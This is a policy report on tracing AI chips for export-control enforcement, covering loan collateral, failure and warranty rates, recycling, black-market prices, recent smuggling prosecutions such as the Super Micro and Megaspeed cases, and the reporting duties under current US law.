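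Cloud companies have borrowed billions of dollars against their chips. The borrower keeps and uses the hardware, and the lender may take it or have it sold if the borrower defaults. The number of chips securing a loan cannot be calculated from the loan's size alone. At $18,500 each, a loan of $1 billion could be secured by about 54,000 used H100s if the lender advanced their full value, or by twice as many if it advanced half. The loan might also be secured by buildings and customer contracts, and in the United States the public notice of a lender's claim can describe the collateral only as all the borrower's assets. Pledged chips can only be counted from the schedules attached to the loan agreements.

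Those schedules could be useful to an investigator because few parties outside the company may hold a list of its chips' serial numbers. A lender loses money if its collateral disappears, so it has reason to record the serial numbers and check that the chips are there. The risk of diversion rises after a default, when the lender or a liquidator wants to sell quickly, often in bulk, and may know little about AI hardware or export law. Staff who could have explained a discrepancy may have left months earlier.

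A company can transfer chips to an affiliate without a sale, price or invoice, and its managers may not think of this as giving the chips up. Export law can treat it differently, since the affiliate may be a new end user or in another country. The corporate group can also sell the affiliate itself. Suppose a Singapore subsidiary owns 2,000 chips and a foreign company buys all its shares. The chips have not moved and the subsidiary still owns them, but the subsidiary now has a different ultimate parent, which is one of the facts that determine whether a sale of chips needs a license. A report that covered only hardware sales would omit the sale of the subsidiary.

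### Warranty returns and how often chips fail

When a chip fails under warranty, the owner returns it to the maker for a replacement. The maker may repair the chip and send it to a different customer, so its original serial number can lawfully turn up at a company that never dealt with the first owner. The maker may also scrap it. NDTV Profit describes a customer in November 2026 who sent in a gaming card for repair and reportedly learned that the manufacturer had discarded it. Another owner lost a warranty claim because the card's serial number had faded. These were consumer products, but a data center whose maker discards a returned chip can likewise prove that it sent the chip, and needs the maker's records to prove what happened next.

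Chip failures matter for detecting diversion because an owner can explain a missing chip by claiming it broke. The best evidence on how many chips need replacing comes from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a study of operating records from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,056 A100s and H100s.

| | Chips | Days observed | Replaced | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
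| A100 | 448 | 895 | 4 | 0.36% |
| H100 | 608 | 146 | 2 | 0.82% |
| Both | 1,056 | | 6 | 0.45% |

The combined rate comes from dividing six replacements by 11.7 million hours of chip operation, or about 1,335 chip-years. With so few replacements, the true rate could by chance alone be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1 percent. The count also leaves out chips that staff replaced during testing, before Delta opened to users, when faults were about ten times as frequent. Delta's chips also run under mild conditions, with average utilization of 41 to 51 percent and liquid cooling that keeps them at around 40°C.

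Cui and colleagues also show why an error log is poor evidence that a chip is permanently unusable. They recorded 16,642 critical errors on the two groups of chips, but only six chips had to be replaced. Many of the others needed only a reset or a server restart. This helps explain the much higher 9 percent annual failure rate that AFP attributes to a Meta study. That rate is extrapolated from faults that interrupted the training of a Llama model, and a chip that stops a training run may be working again the next day.

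Older hardware failed in large numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of the 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and uses that figure to set a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, and the replacement chips its staff installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. New chips can also fail early. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous set of notes, attributes to the analyst Dylan Patel a claim that 15 percent of installed Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) had to go back to the maker. This evidence is thin, and the notes describe the problem as early failure that testing can screen out.

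The company in the earlier stock balance scrapped 300 chips and returned 45. With about 12,000 chips on average, it would replace around 54 a year at Delta's rate, about 1,080 at Meta's and about 3,600 at Titan's. Its total of 345 is more than six times the Delta figure and less than a third of the Meta figure, which is a reason to ask questions but nowhere near proof of diversion. If the Delta figure is right, the other 291 chips would be worth more than $5 million second-hand as H100s, which is enough to justify asking.

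Warranty claims are a good first check on reported failures. An owner who scraps a faulty chip in its second year gives up a free replacement, which makes little business sense. The maker can confirm how many claims the owner filed and for which serial numbers. The owner should also have maintenance records for each chip, which are practical to keep at scale. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) uses logs that link installations, failures and removals to serial numbers and positions for more than 14,000 GPU locations. An owner with many more failures than its peers may have bad cooling, a bad batch of chips or a heavy workload, which such records would show. If it has no records and no warranty claims, the case for a physical inspection is strong.

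### Donation, recycling and certificates of destruction

A university or charity that accepts donated AI servers becomes responsible for export-controlled hardware, perhaps without anyone on its staff knowing. The donor's gift letter and receipt are good evidence of the donation, but the risk of diversion comes a few years later, when the recipient sells the servers as surplus equipment.

Recyclers usually test the equipment they receive, resell what works, take useful parts from the rest and shred what remains. Their paperwork may describe a load only as a number of pallets or kilograms of computer equipment, which is enough detail for a waste regulator but not for tracing a particular chip.

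A certificate of destruction is a signed statement, normally from the recycler, that it destroyed specific items on a given date. If the certificate lists serial numbers, it identifies the hardware and makes a named company answerable for the claim. If one of those chips later turns up in a working server, investigators know whose statement was false, or at least whose process failed. But the certificate does not prove that anyone other than the recycler saw the destruction, or that the destroyed items were the chips listed, since someone may have swapped the labels.

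The certificate may not cover the AI chips. Companies mostly want these documents to protect their data, which is stored on drives. The memory on an AI chip loses its contents when the power goes off, so a security manager may not care what happens to the GPUs. The recycler can then issue a truthful certificate for 400 shredded drives and resell the 400 GPUs from the same servers. Anyone relying on a certificate has to check which components it lists.

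A recycler that agrees to shred 100 working H100s also has a reason to cheat, because it could sell them for about $1.85 million. Honest firms will shred them, but a signature does little to stop a dishonest firm from selling them. An observer who reads each chip's number electronically while it still runs, then watches it go into the shredder, would provide better evidence. This would be excessive for V100s worth $60 each but reasonable for H100s.

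Parts of a discarded server can return to use. The GPUs in many AI servers are modules that a technician can remove from a larger board. Someone with two broken servers can often build one that works, and a skilled repairer can move a processor to a new circuit board with a new label. Destroying only the chassis therefore leaves the processors available for reuse. An intact shell can also be used to deceive inspectors. US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers already shipped to China.

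### What an older chip is worth to a restricted buyer

Some buyers in China pay far more than the US price for hardware they cannot easily get. Nvidia's DGX B300, an eight-chip server, costs about $400,000 in the United States and more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) on the Chinese black market, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which cites the Financial Times and its interviews with chip traders.

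Used chips seem to command a similar premium. *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million*, from the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), gives a September price of 870,000 yuan for eight A100 80GB modules, or roughly $128,000 at the exchange rate in Thubron's article. Eight such chips cost $46,400 on the second-hand market that Cao and colleagues surveyed in March, over $80,000 less. The comparison is rough because the prices are six months apart and the Chinese figure may be an asking price, but even half the difference would pay for a lot of freight and false paperwork. The modules may also have entered China lawfully before the controls began.

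Age reduces a chip's value less for running AI models than for training the largest ones. Del Sozzo (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that memory size and bandwidth double every 3.3 to 3.4 years, more slowly than computing performance. On that trend, a chip six years behind has a little under a third of the memory and bandwidth of a current one. Running a model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so an old chip is less outdated for this use than its TPP suggests. Old chips are less suited to training the largest models, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly and old ones have slower connections.

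In a practical test, the cluster of used V100s ran Llama-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, using software written to suit the old hardware. It produced 0.20 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each dollar spent on GPUs, compared with 0.19 for used A100s, 0.13 for used H100s and 0.06 for new B200s. These figures exclude the cost of electricity, which is the main weakness of old chips. Cao and colleagues conclude that such a cluster makes financial sense only where power is cheap.

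Princeton CITP argues that an old chip's resale value approaches zero once the chip costs more to power and cool than its output earns. That holds for buyers who are free to choose a newer chip. A buyer restricted by export controls has to compare the A100 with a domestic chip or a smuggled server at nearly three times the American price, and may accept an electricity bill that would lead an American company to retire the hardware. A military laboratory may not need the chip to earn anything.

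Restricted buyers also need spare chips. Nvidia has warned that it will not service or support diverted systems, so the owner of a smuggled server cannot return a failed chip under warranty. A scrapped server with three working chips is valuable to that owner, which is another reason to record what recyclers do with parts.

AI chips eventually lose nearly all their resale value. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch and now sells for $60, too little to justify much effort by a smuggler. The A100 has not reached that point after six years. American tax law treats such equipment as five-year property, according to Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*. A reporting rule that followed the tax schedule would have stopped covering the oldest A100s while they were still worth thousands of dollars each.

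## What the diversion cases show about false records

US prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling. The Commerce and Justice departments gave that total in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes. At least two people have pleaded guilty, but most of the accusations have not gone to trial, and several of the people and companies involved deny them.

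The table covers three prosecutions, a press investigation into 22 servers in Shanghai, and the official inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers.

| Case | Period and quantity | Alleged route | Record said to be false | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 2024–2025; about $2.5 billion of servers sold to one buyer | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Papers naming the buyer as end user; data center leases | Indictment of three people in March 2026; one guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
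| Greg Lui | 2023–2024; over $300 million of servers | California, Malaysia or Singapore, China | Papers telling manufacturers that the users were in Malaysia and Singapore | Indictment in September 2026, arrest on 1 October |
| Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China and the Coast Guard seized 56 in May 2026 | Taiwan to China | The account of the buyer's needs and funds | Indictment of nine people in August 2026 |
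| Dell servers | 22 servers; date of transfer unknown | Singapore to Shanghai, by an unknown path | None made public for these servers | The buyer, Aperia, denies wrongdoing; its chief executive awaits trial in Singapore |
| Megaspeed | Inquiry since 2024; about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not at first find | Southeast Asia to China (suspected) | None made public; Singapore is looking into possible false declarations | Criminal investigation without charges; on the Entity List since November 2026 |

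All five cases began with an apparently ordinary sale of new hardware to a company that could lawfully buy it. Any diversion happened at a later handover, after the manufacturer's records ended.

### The buyer in the Super Micro case

The largest case is against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. A Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. The builder assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them and sent them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty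 to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

The Justice Department values Company-1's purchases at $2.5 billion and alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no total for the diverted servers, but press accounts often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

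Server prices allow a rough conversion from dollars to chips. The 27 H100 servers in one of Lui's orders cost about $281,000 each, and a newer B300 server costs about $400,000 in the United States. At those prices, $2.5 billion buys about 6,000 to 9,000 servers, or about 50,000 to 71,000 chips at eight per server. Each server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so Company-1 would have needed 60 to 90 megawatts to run them all. Prosecutors say it didn't have the space. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the indictment's claim that Chang helped produce false leases to make Company-1 seem to have enough data center capacity.

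A sales report from Super Micro would probably not have exposed any of this. It would have correctly named Company-1 as the buyer, and Company-1 could have reported acquiring the same servers, so the two reports would have matched. The alleged lie was about what Company-1 would do with the servers afterwards, which a seller's report doesn't cover.

The scheme would have been harder to hide once Company-1 had to file its own report. If Company-1 had reported truthfully, it would have named a recipient in China that nobody had a license to supply. To report a false sale, it would have needed another buyer in the region that was able to take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers and willing to confirm the purchase. If it had reported no disposals, the servers would have remained in its expected stock, and an inspector could have asked to see them.

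The defendants allegedly prepared for that request. According to the Justice Department, they set out thousands of dummy servers (non-working replicas) where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors saw dummies in August 2025. Sun and a broker later prepared some of the same dummies, with serial number labels, for a Commerce Department inspection, which Nonpro Archive dates to December. A missing disposal report would have led to a physical count, but an inspector counting by eye might have found the expected number of boxes with the expected labels. The case is a reason not to rely on records just because they balance, even if an inspector has checked them on site.

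It also shows how much money and effort the deception had come to require. Somebody had to obtain thousands of replicas, rent warehouses for them and keep the story consistent through at least two visits. It was also visibly odd throughout that a company that had spent billions of dollars on AI servers was keeping them in a warehouse, where they earned nothing.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the accused deceived the company too. If so, the company had much of the relevant information, but a board member was working against the employees who interpreted it. Reports to an outside agency would have shown the same growth in orders to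 officials whom the defendants could not overrule.

At the prices above, $510 million buys 1,300 to 1,800 servers, and these allegedly left for China within about three weeks. A quarterly report would have arrived after they had gone. Its main use would have been to stop the next order, which matters a good deal when orders continue for two years.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware reported a trial date of 2 November for Liaw, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that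 the court has postponed the trial to March 2027.

### Shipping papers that cover one leg

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a technology company in the Los Angeles area. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who alleges that Lui sold the hardware to the Chinese government. At the indictment's price for H100 servers, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers containing a total of 8,500 chips. Some of the hardware was older A100s, so the true number may be higher.

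The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the order for 27 servers. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, one of Lui's co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

The packing list may have been accurate. The servers probably did go to Kuala Lumpur, and a customs officer comparing the list with the boxes would have found nothing wrong. Prosecutors object instead to the documents that Lui and others gave the manufacturers. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes those documents as misrepresenting where the products would end up. At the time, shipping such servers to an ordinary customer in Malaysia or Singapore did not require a license (BIS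 has since changed this), so the paperwork only had to show a believable Malaysian customer.

A disposal report from Earthmade would have had to name that customer and give the 27 serial numbers. If Earthmade had named a freight forwarder, the entry would have looked odd. If it had named a real Malaysian company, officials could have asked the company whether it had the servers, but they would have had to act quickly, and the company would have had no duty to answer an American agency. The Malaysian official who received the email, if it is genuine, knew the essential fact soon after the shipment. The American indictment came in September 2026, for a scheme that prosecutors date to 2023 and 2024.

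In a Texas case, the false entry was the description of the goods. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over exporting or trying to export about $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, and that prosecutors said the chips were listed on shipping papers as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers. In the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

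Reports from both companies might have exposed Hsu at his first shipment. The North Carolina supplier had no evident reason to lie about what it had sold, so its report would have listed AI chips by serial number. Hao Global would then have had to show the chips, name a buyer for them, or explain why it was exporting adapters it had never bought. But the supplier's sale to Texas was not an export, so a rule that covered only exports would have left out the supplier's report, the only truthful record in the chain.

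Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) adds that prosecutors accuse two other businessmen in the operation, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, of conspiring with a Hong Kong logistics company. The network allegedly relabeled Nvidia chips as generic computer parts, using labels to deceive, as in the Super Micro case. Yuan allegedly helped to organize sham inspections.

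Some patterns are visible only across many records. In the ALX Solutions case, the Department of Justice says the company made a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. One delivery to a freight forwarder is unremarkable, but a list of 21 deliveries with no end user for any of them would have been hard to miss. ALX could have avoided reporting such a list only by omitting sales or inventing end users.

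### The Taiwanese buyer

The Taiwanese case is smaller, but part of the cargo never arrived. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August, including an Nvidia manager and employees of Super Micro. The case concerns 130 Nvidia B300 servers, worth about $52 million at the American price and about $143 million on the black market in China.

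According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the Nvidia manager allegedly helped get the company's approval to sell the 130 servers to a local infrastructure provider that did not have room for them in its Taiwanese data center. Prosecutors also say that the provider lacked the funds, that the money came from a Chinese entity, and that the manager concealed this. He faces charges of forgery and breach of trust, with a maximum of five years in prison. Taiwan has not yet aligned its export rules with American ones, so its prosecutors have to bring such cases under other local laws.

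Nvidia disputes the case against its employee. It says it investigated thoroughly and found no sign that he knew of a diversion effort by people at other companies.

The builder's sales report would again have shown a lawful customer, but here the servers allegedly left in at least two batches. After the first 74 had gone, the provider should have had 56 of its 130 servers left. A truthful disposal report would have named a Chinese buyer. If the provider had filed no report, its records would still have listed 130 servers, and a count at that point would have found at least 74 missing before the last 56 were on their way. The Coast Guard found those 56 without the help of a disposal report, and NDTV Profit does not link the seizure to any discrepancy in the provider's accounts.

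Nvidia has also rejected the general idea that a customer's lack of space is suspicious. Asked about earlier sales to companies that allegedly had too little room and then diverted the hardware, it replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America and no "red flag". This is a fair point when the order is placed, because chips can take months to arrive and a growing company may well order them before its building is finished. The argument is much weaker six months after delivery. By then the company either has the servers somewhere or has given them up, and it would have to report which.

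### Twenty-two servers in Shanghai

The Dell server case comes closest to a public demonstration of tracing by serial number. Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was then an official Nvidia partner, bought 22 servers with Nvidia H800 chips from Dell. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Business Today summarizes, the same servers ended up at Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. The reporters relied on documents submitted to Chinese authorities and a person familiar with the transaction, and checked the serial numbers with a source who knew about Dell's sale.

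The match connects the first buyer with the reported final location, but how the servers got from Aperia to Shanghai remains unclear. A disposal report from Aperia would have covered this gap. If Aperia had reported selling the servers, investigators could have investigated its buyer next. If it had claimed to still have them, the Chinese documents would have contradicted that claim.

The date of the transfer also matters. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the first US export limits, and the United States did not restrict its export to China until 2023. A server that reached Shanghai before the new restriction took effect might have needed no license, while the same shipment a year later would have been diversion. A dated report with a carrier's receipt could show when the server was shipped, which serial numbers cannot do.

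Dell says it stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about unauthorized diversion. That month, Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg's reporting does not establish that Nvidia knowingly helped.

At eight chips per server, the shipment comes to 176 chips, which is very small compared with the others. Tracing even those chips required a leak from the seller's side and access to papers filed in China.

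### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Alice Huang, who founded Shanghai Longteng, also founded Megaspeed. According to the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and carried out an end-use check with Singaporean officers that June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, as Business Today notes. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed the offenses it was investigating. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls.

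In 2025 Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips that Megaspeed had bought, according to NDTV Profit. Nvidia later told Bloomberg that it had visited separate warehouses and found the missing hardware. It would not say how many servers it saw or when Megaspeed would install them.

Nvidia had in effect drawn up a stock balance by comparing its sales records with the results of a physical search. The result shows how hard a shortfall can be to interpret. At $35,000 each, the chips would have cost about $1.75 billion, a large sum to leave unused in a warehouse. But the explanation may be true, since data centers are often finished late.

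A disposal report from Megaspeed might not have resolved the matter by itself. Moving chips from a data center to the company's own warehouse is not a disposal, so Megaspeed could have reported no disposals whether or not it was honest. Officials would also have needed a list of where the chips were. But by reporting no disposals, Megaspeed would have claimed that it still held every chip with those serial numbers. Finding even one of them in a Chinese data center would have shown that the claim was false.

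Reports would also have saved time at the start of the inquiry, which had been open for months before Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records. If sellers had already been filing those records, investigators could have begun with the list of chips and gone straight to the visit.

Records would have to move between governments as well. Mint reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry has been investigating several companies since February 2025, including Megaspeed and Super Micro, over possible false declarations about server purchases. The ministry complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent, and said that the ministry had repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help. Super Micro says it has been responsive and that Megaspeed was never its customer. In this case a foreign government was seeking an American seller's records, whereas American discussions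 of the subject usually assume that the foreign buyer's records are the ones that can't be obtained.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings, in a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questions how much the listing adds for chips made in Taiwan, although other rules already cover those chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for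 lower-performance chips*.

One of the seven companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that in 2024 Apex lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. The loan still shows why a report should cover seizures by lenders. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken over its chips, they would have passed to a company with a Chinese parent without anyone selling or moving them.

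### Who paid for the hardware

In several of these cases, the money came from somebody other than the supposed customer, which an ordinary disposal report would not record.

Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Hsu's company had almost no assets and financed its purchases with more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China. A Chinese entity allegedly paid for the Taiwanese servers. The ALX case followed the same pattern.

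Writing a false recipient on a form is easy, but paying for $7.6 million of servers through that recipient is harder, because the real buyer has to trust an intermediary with the money and the intermediary needs a bank that will not ask about it. It would therefore be useful to add a field for the payer's name to the form described earlier. The seller already has the name on its bank statement, and an investigator could check the entry against the bank's own records, which the seller did not write.

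The third-party payment field would mainly help officials decide which of several hundred sales to look at first. Such payments do not prove diversion, because parent companies also pay for subsidiaries and lenders pay suppliers directly.

### New hardware and its first owners

The servers in the Super Micro, Lui and Taiwanese cases were new, and Aperia bought its 22 from Dell. Megaspeed's chips came through Nvidia's own sales channels. In the smaller American prosecutions, the chips seem to have come from similar sources, where the source is known. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence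 Technology* reports that prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips. The defendants in these two cases and the Super Micro, Lui, Hsu and ALX cases are 16 people and one company, which matches the official total of 17 defendants in six investigations.

None of these cases is known to have started with a data center selling its old chips. This seriously limits the value of disposal reports from data centers. Even if every American cloud company had filed perfect reports on its retired hardware since 2023, those reports would probably not have exposed any of the schemes.

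Reports from the first foreign buyers and the small American traders would have been far more useful. Company-1, Earthmade, Hao Global and the Taiwanese provider each stood between the supplier and China, and each should have had to account for what it passed on. So the definition of a covered owner matters more than the details of the form. A rule that applied only to companies operating data centers would miss traders that resell servers without running them. Requiring owners to report only their holdings at the end of each quarter would also miss a trader that bought 27 servers in April and shipped them in May, because it would truthfully report none at the end of March and none at the end of June.

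The cases may understate diversion in the used market. Prosecutors find diversion that leaves evidence, and sales of new servers leave plenty because they involve a manufacturer with a compliance department, export filings, and payments in the millions. Someone buying forty used A100s from a broker and sending them abroad in small lots would leave much less. Chinese buyers do seem to pay a premium for used A100s, and the H100s from the large purchases of 2023 are only now reaching the age at which many owners sell. The court record cannot show whether diversion of used chips is rare or is common but seldom noticed.

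### Estimates of the total

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, and he repeated this in May 2025. NDTV Profit describes him as later playing down the size of the trade and stressing the responsibilities of other companies in the supply chain. Few people now dispute that smuggling happens, but they still disagree about its size.

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to work largely from published accounts of smuggling and judge how much had never come to light. In 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported a figure of about 240,000 chips, which Reuters could not verify. Neither figure is an actual count, and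 the higher one is best treated as a claim until someone publishes the evidence for it.

Adding up the cases gives another rough measure. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, and the Lui and Hsu hardware is valued at H100 prices, the total is between 64,000 and 85,000 chips over about three years, including the 74 Taiwanese servers and the 22 from Dell. Super Micro's customer accounts for around four-fifths of that total. If the count for that case includes only the $510 million worth of servers that the Justice Department specifically says went to China, the total falls to between 24,000 and 29,000 chips.

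Both totals are well below CNAS's central estimate for 2024 alone. Either most smuggling has escaped prosecution or the estimate is too high, and the gap doesn't show which. The unresolved Megaspeed case could also substantially change this comparison, because the 50,000 chips that Nvidia says it eventually found in Megaspeed's warehouses equal more than a third of the central estimate.

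## What must be reported under the law as it stands

American law does not require owners of AI chips to report each sale or disposal to the government. It imposes four narrower duties: to obtain a license for certain transactions, to file data on shipments leaving the country, to keep records, and to send BIS special reports. These duties give officials fairly good information about a new server's first export from the United States, patchy information about later sales, and almost none about scrapping.

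### Four separate duties

Whoever makes the next export, reexport or in-country transfer must first obtain any required license. Whether a sale needs a license depends partly on where the chip is going. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the basic license requirement for AI chips now applies, with exceptions for some partners, to countries on three EAR lists, which BIS keeps for reasons of national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. The November 2026 rule added five more countries.

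The buyer's ownership also matters. The license requirement for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries became less clear when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and BIS did not settle it until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. If an investigator finds unlicensed chips at a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, the delivery date may help distinguish a smuggler from a seller who misread the rules.

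A sale between two American companies inside the United States normally needs no license, because it is not an export. An owner also doesn't need a license to shred a chip on its own premises. Giving a working chip to a recycler abroad may need a license, because the recycler may count as a new user.

The second duty is to file shipment data. The exporter or its agent must submit it through the Automated Export System before the goods leave the United States. In a January 2026 rule, BIS estimates that a filing takes three minutes (Federal Register, 2026). The filing lists the consignee, the destination, the type, quantity and value of the goods, and any license, but it has no field for chip serial numbers. Only exports from the United States require a filing, so a company must file to ship a server from California to Singapore but not to send it on to Malaysia. Domestic sales and scrapping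 don't require a filing either.

Under the third duty, companies must keep their records of an export, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years. The same applies to any reexport or foreign transfer they know about. They must produce these records if BIS asks but do not submit them routinely, so the records help only once an investigator knows whom to ask. Five years is also short compared with the life of a chip. A company that exported A100s in November 2021 can now discard its records, unless it knows of a later reexport or BIS has requested them. Export law does not require records of a purely domestic sale or of a chip's destruction, though the owner will probably keep some record for its accountants.

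The fourth duty, to report to BIS, applies only to particular products and events. Lexaris's *15 CFR Part 743* lists the reports that the EAR required before November 2026. They concern high-performance computers, thermal cameras, conventional arms and some advanced chips made by foundries, among other things. BIS's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), introduced the foundry reports. Another report covers goods on a list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Only exporters must file it, and BIS states that it "does not require reports for reexports". None of the listed reports deals with scrap or with an owner's sales of used hardware.

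### The license requirement for five countries

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 requires a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or a presidential adviser.

The license requirement for transfers within those countries matters most for tracing. In October 2026, a data center in Kuala Lumpur could have sold a used server to a bank in the same city without a license, if the bank had no restricted parent and nothing looked suspicious. The same sale now requires a license. BIS would learn of such a sale from the license application, provided the seller knows the rule and obeys it.

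BIS decides these applications case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says officials will consider national security, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Most license exceptions do not apply.

A license application is weaker evidence than a report of a completed sale, because it describes what the seller intends to do. If BIS approves the sale of 500 servers and the seller delivers 300, officials cannot tell from the license alone. They can compare the license with shipment filings if the servers are exported from the United States. A resale inside Malaysia produces no American filings, so BIS would have to make reporting a condition of the license or ask for the seller's records.

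The rule also has a transitional exception that lets goods already in transit on 19 November travel under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December. An unlicensed delivery to Johor in early December could therefore be lawful, and a carrier's receipt would show whether the server had left by 19 November.

### The exemption for American companies and its monthly report

A supplier does not need the new license if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has its ultimate parent there. Instead, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report under § 743.10, a new section of the EAR. This report is the closest current law comes to a sales report for AI chips. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters, reexporters and transferors must all file it, so it covers some resales abroad.

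The report is due on the first business day of the following month. BIS would learn of a sale on 2 November by 1 December, and of a sale on 30 November by the next day. This is much faster than the quarterly reporting discussed earlier, but a server can leave a warehouse within hours. The table compares the contents that National Law Review lists for this report with those of a full disposal report.

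| Information | In the monthly report? |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Yes |
| Date of the transaction | Yes |
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | Yes |
| Ultimate destination | Yes, with any additional end users |
| Product name, product code, export classification and TPP | Yes |
| Serial numbers | No |
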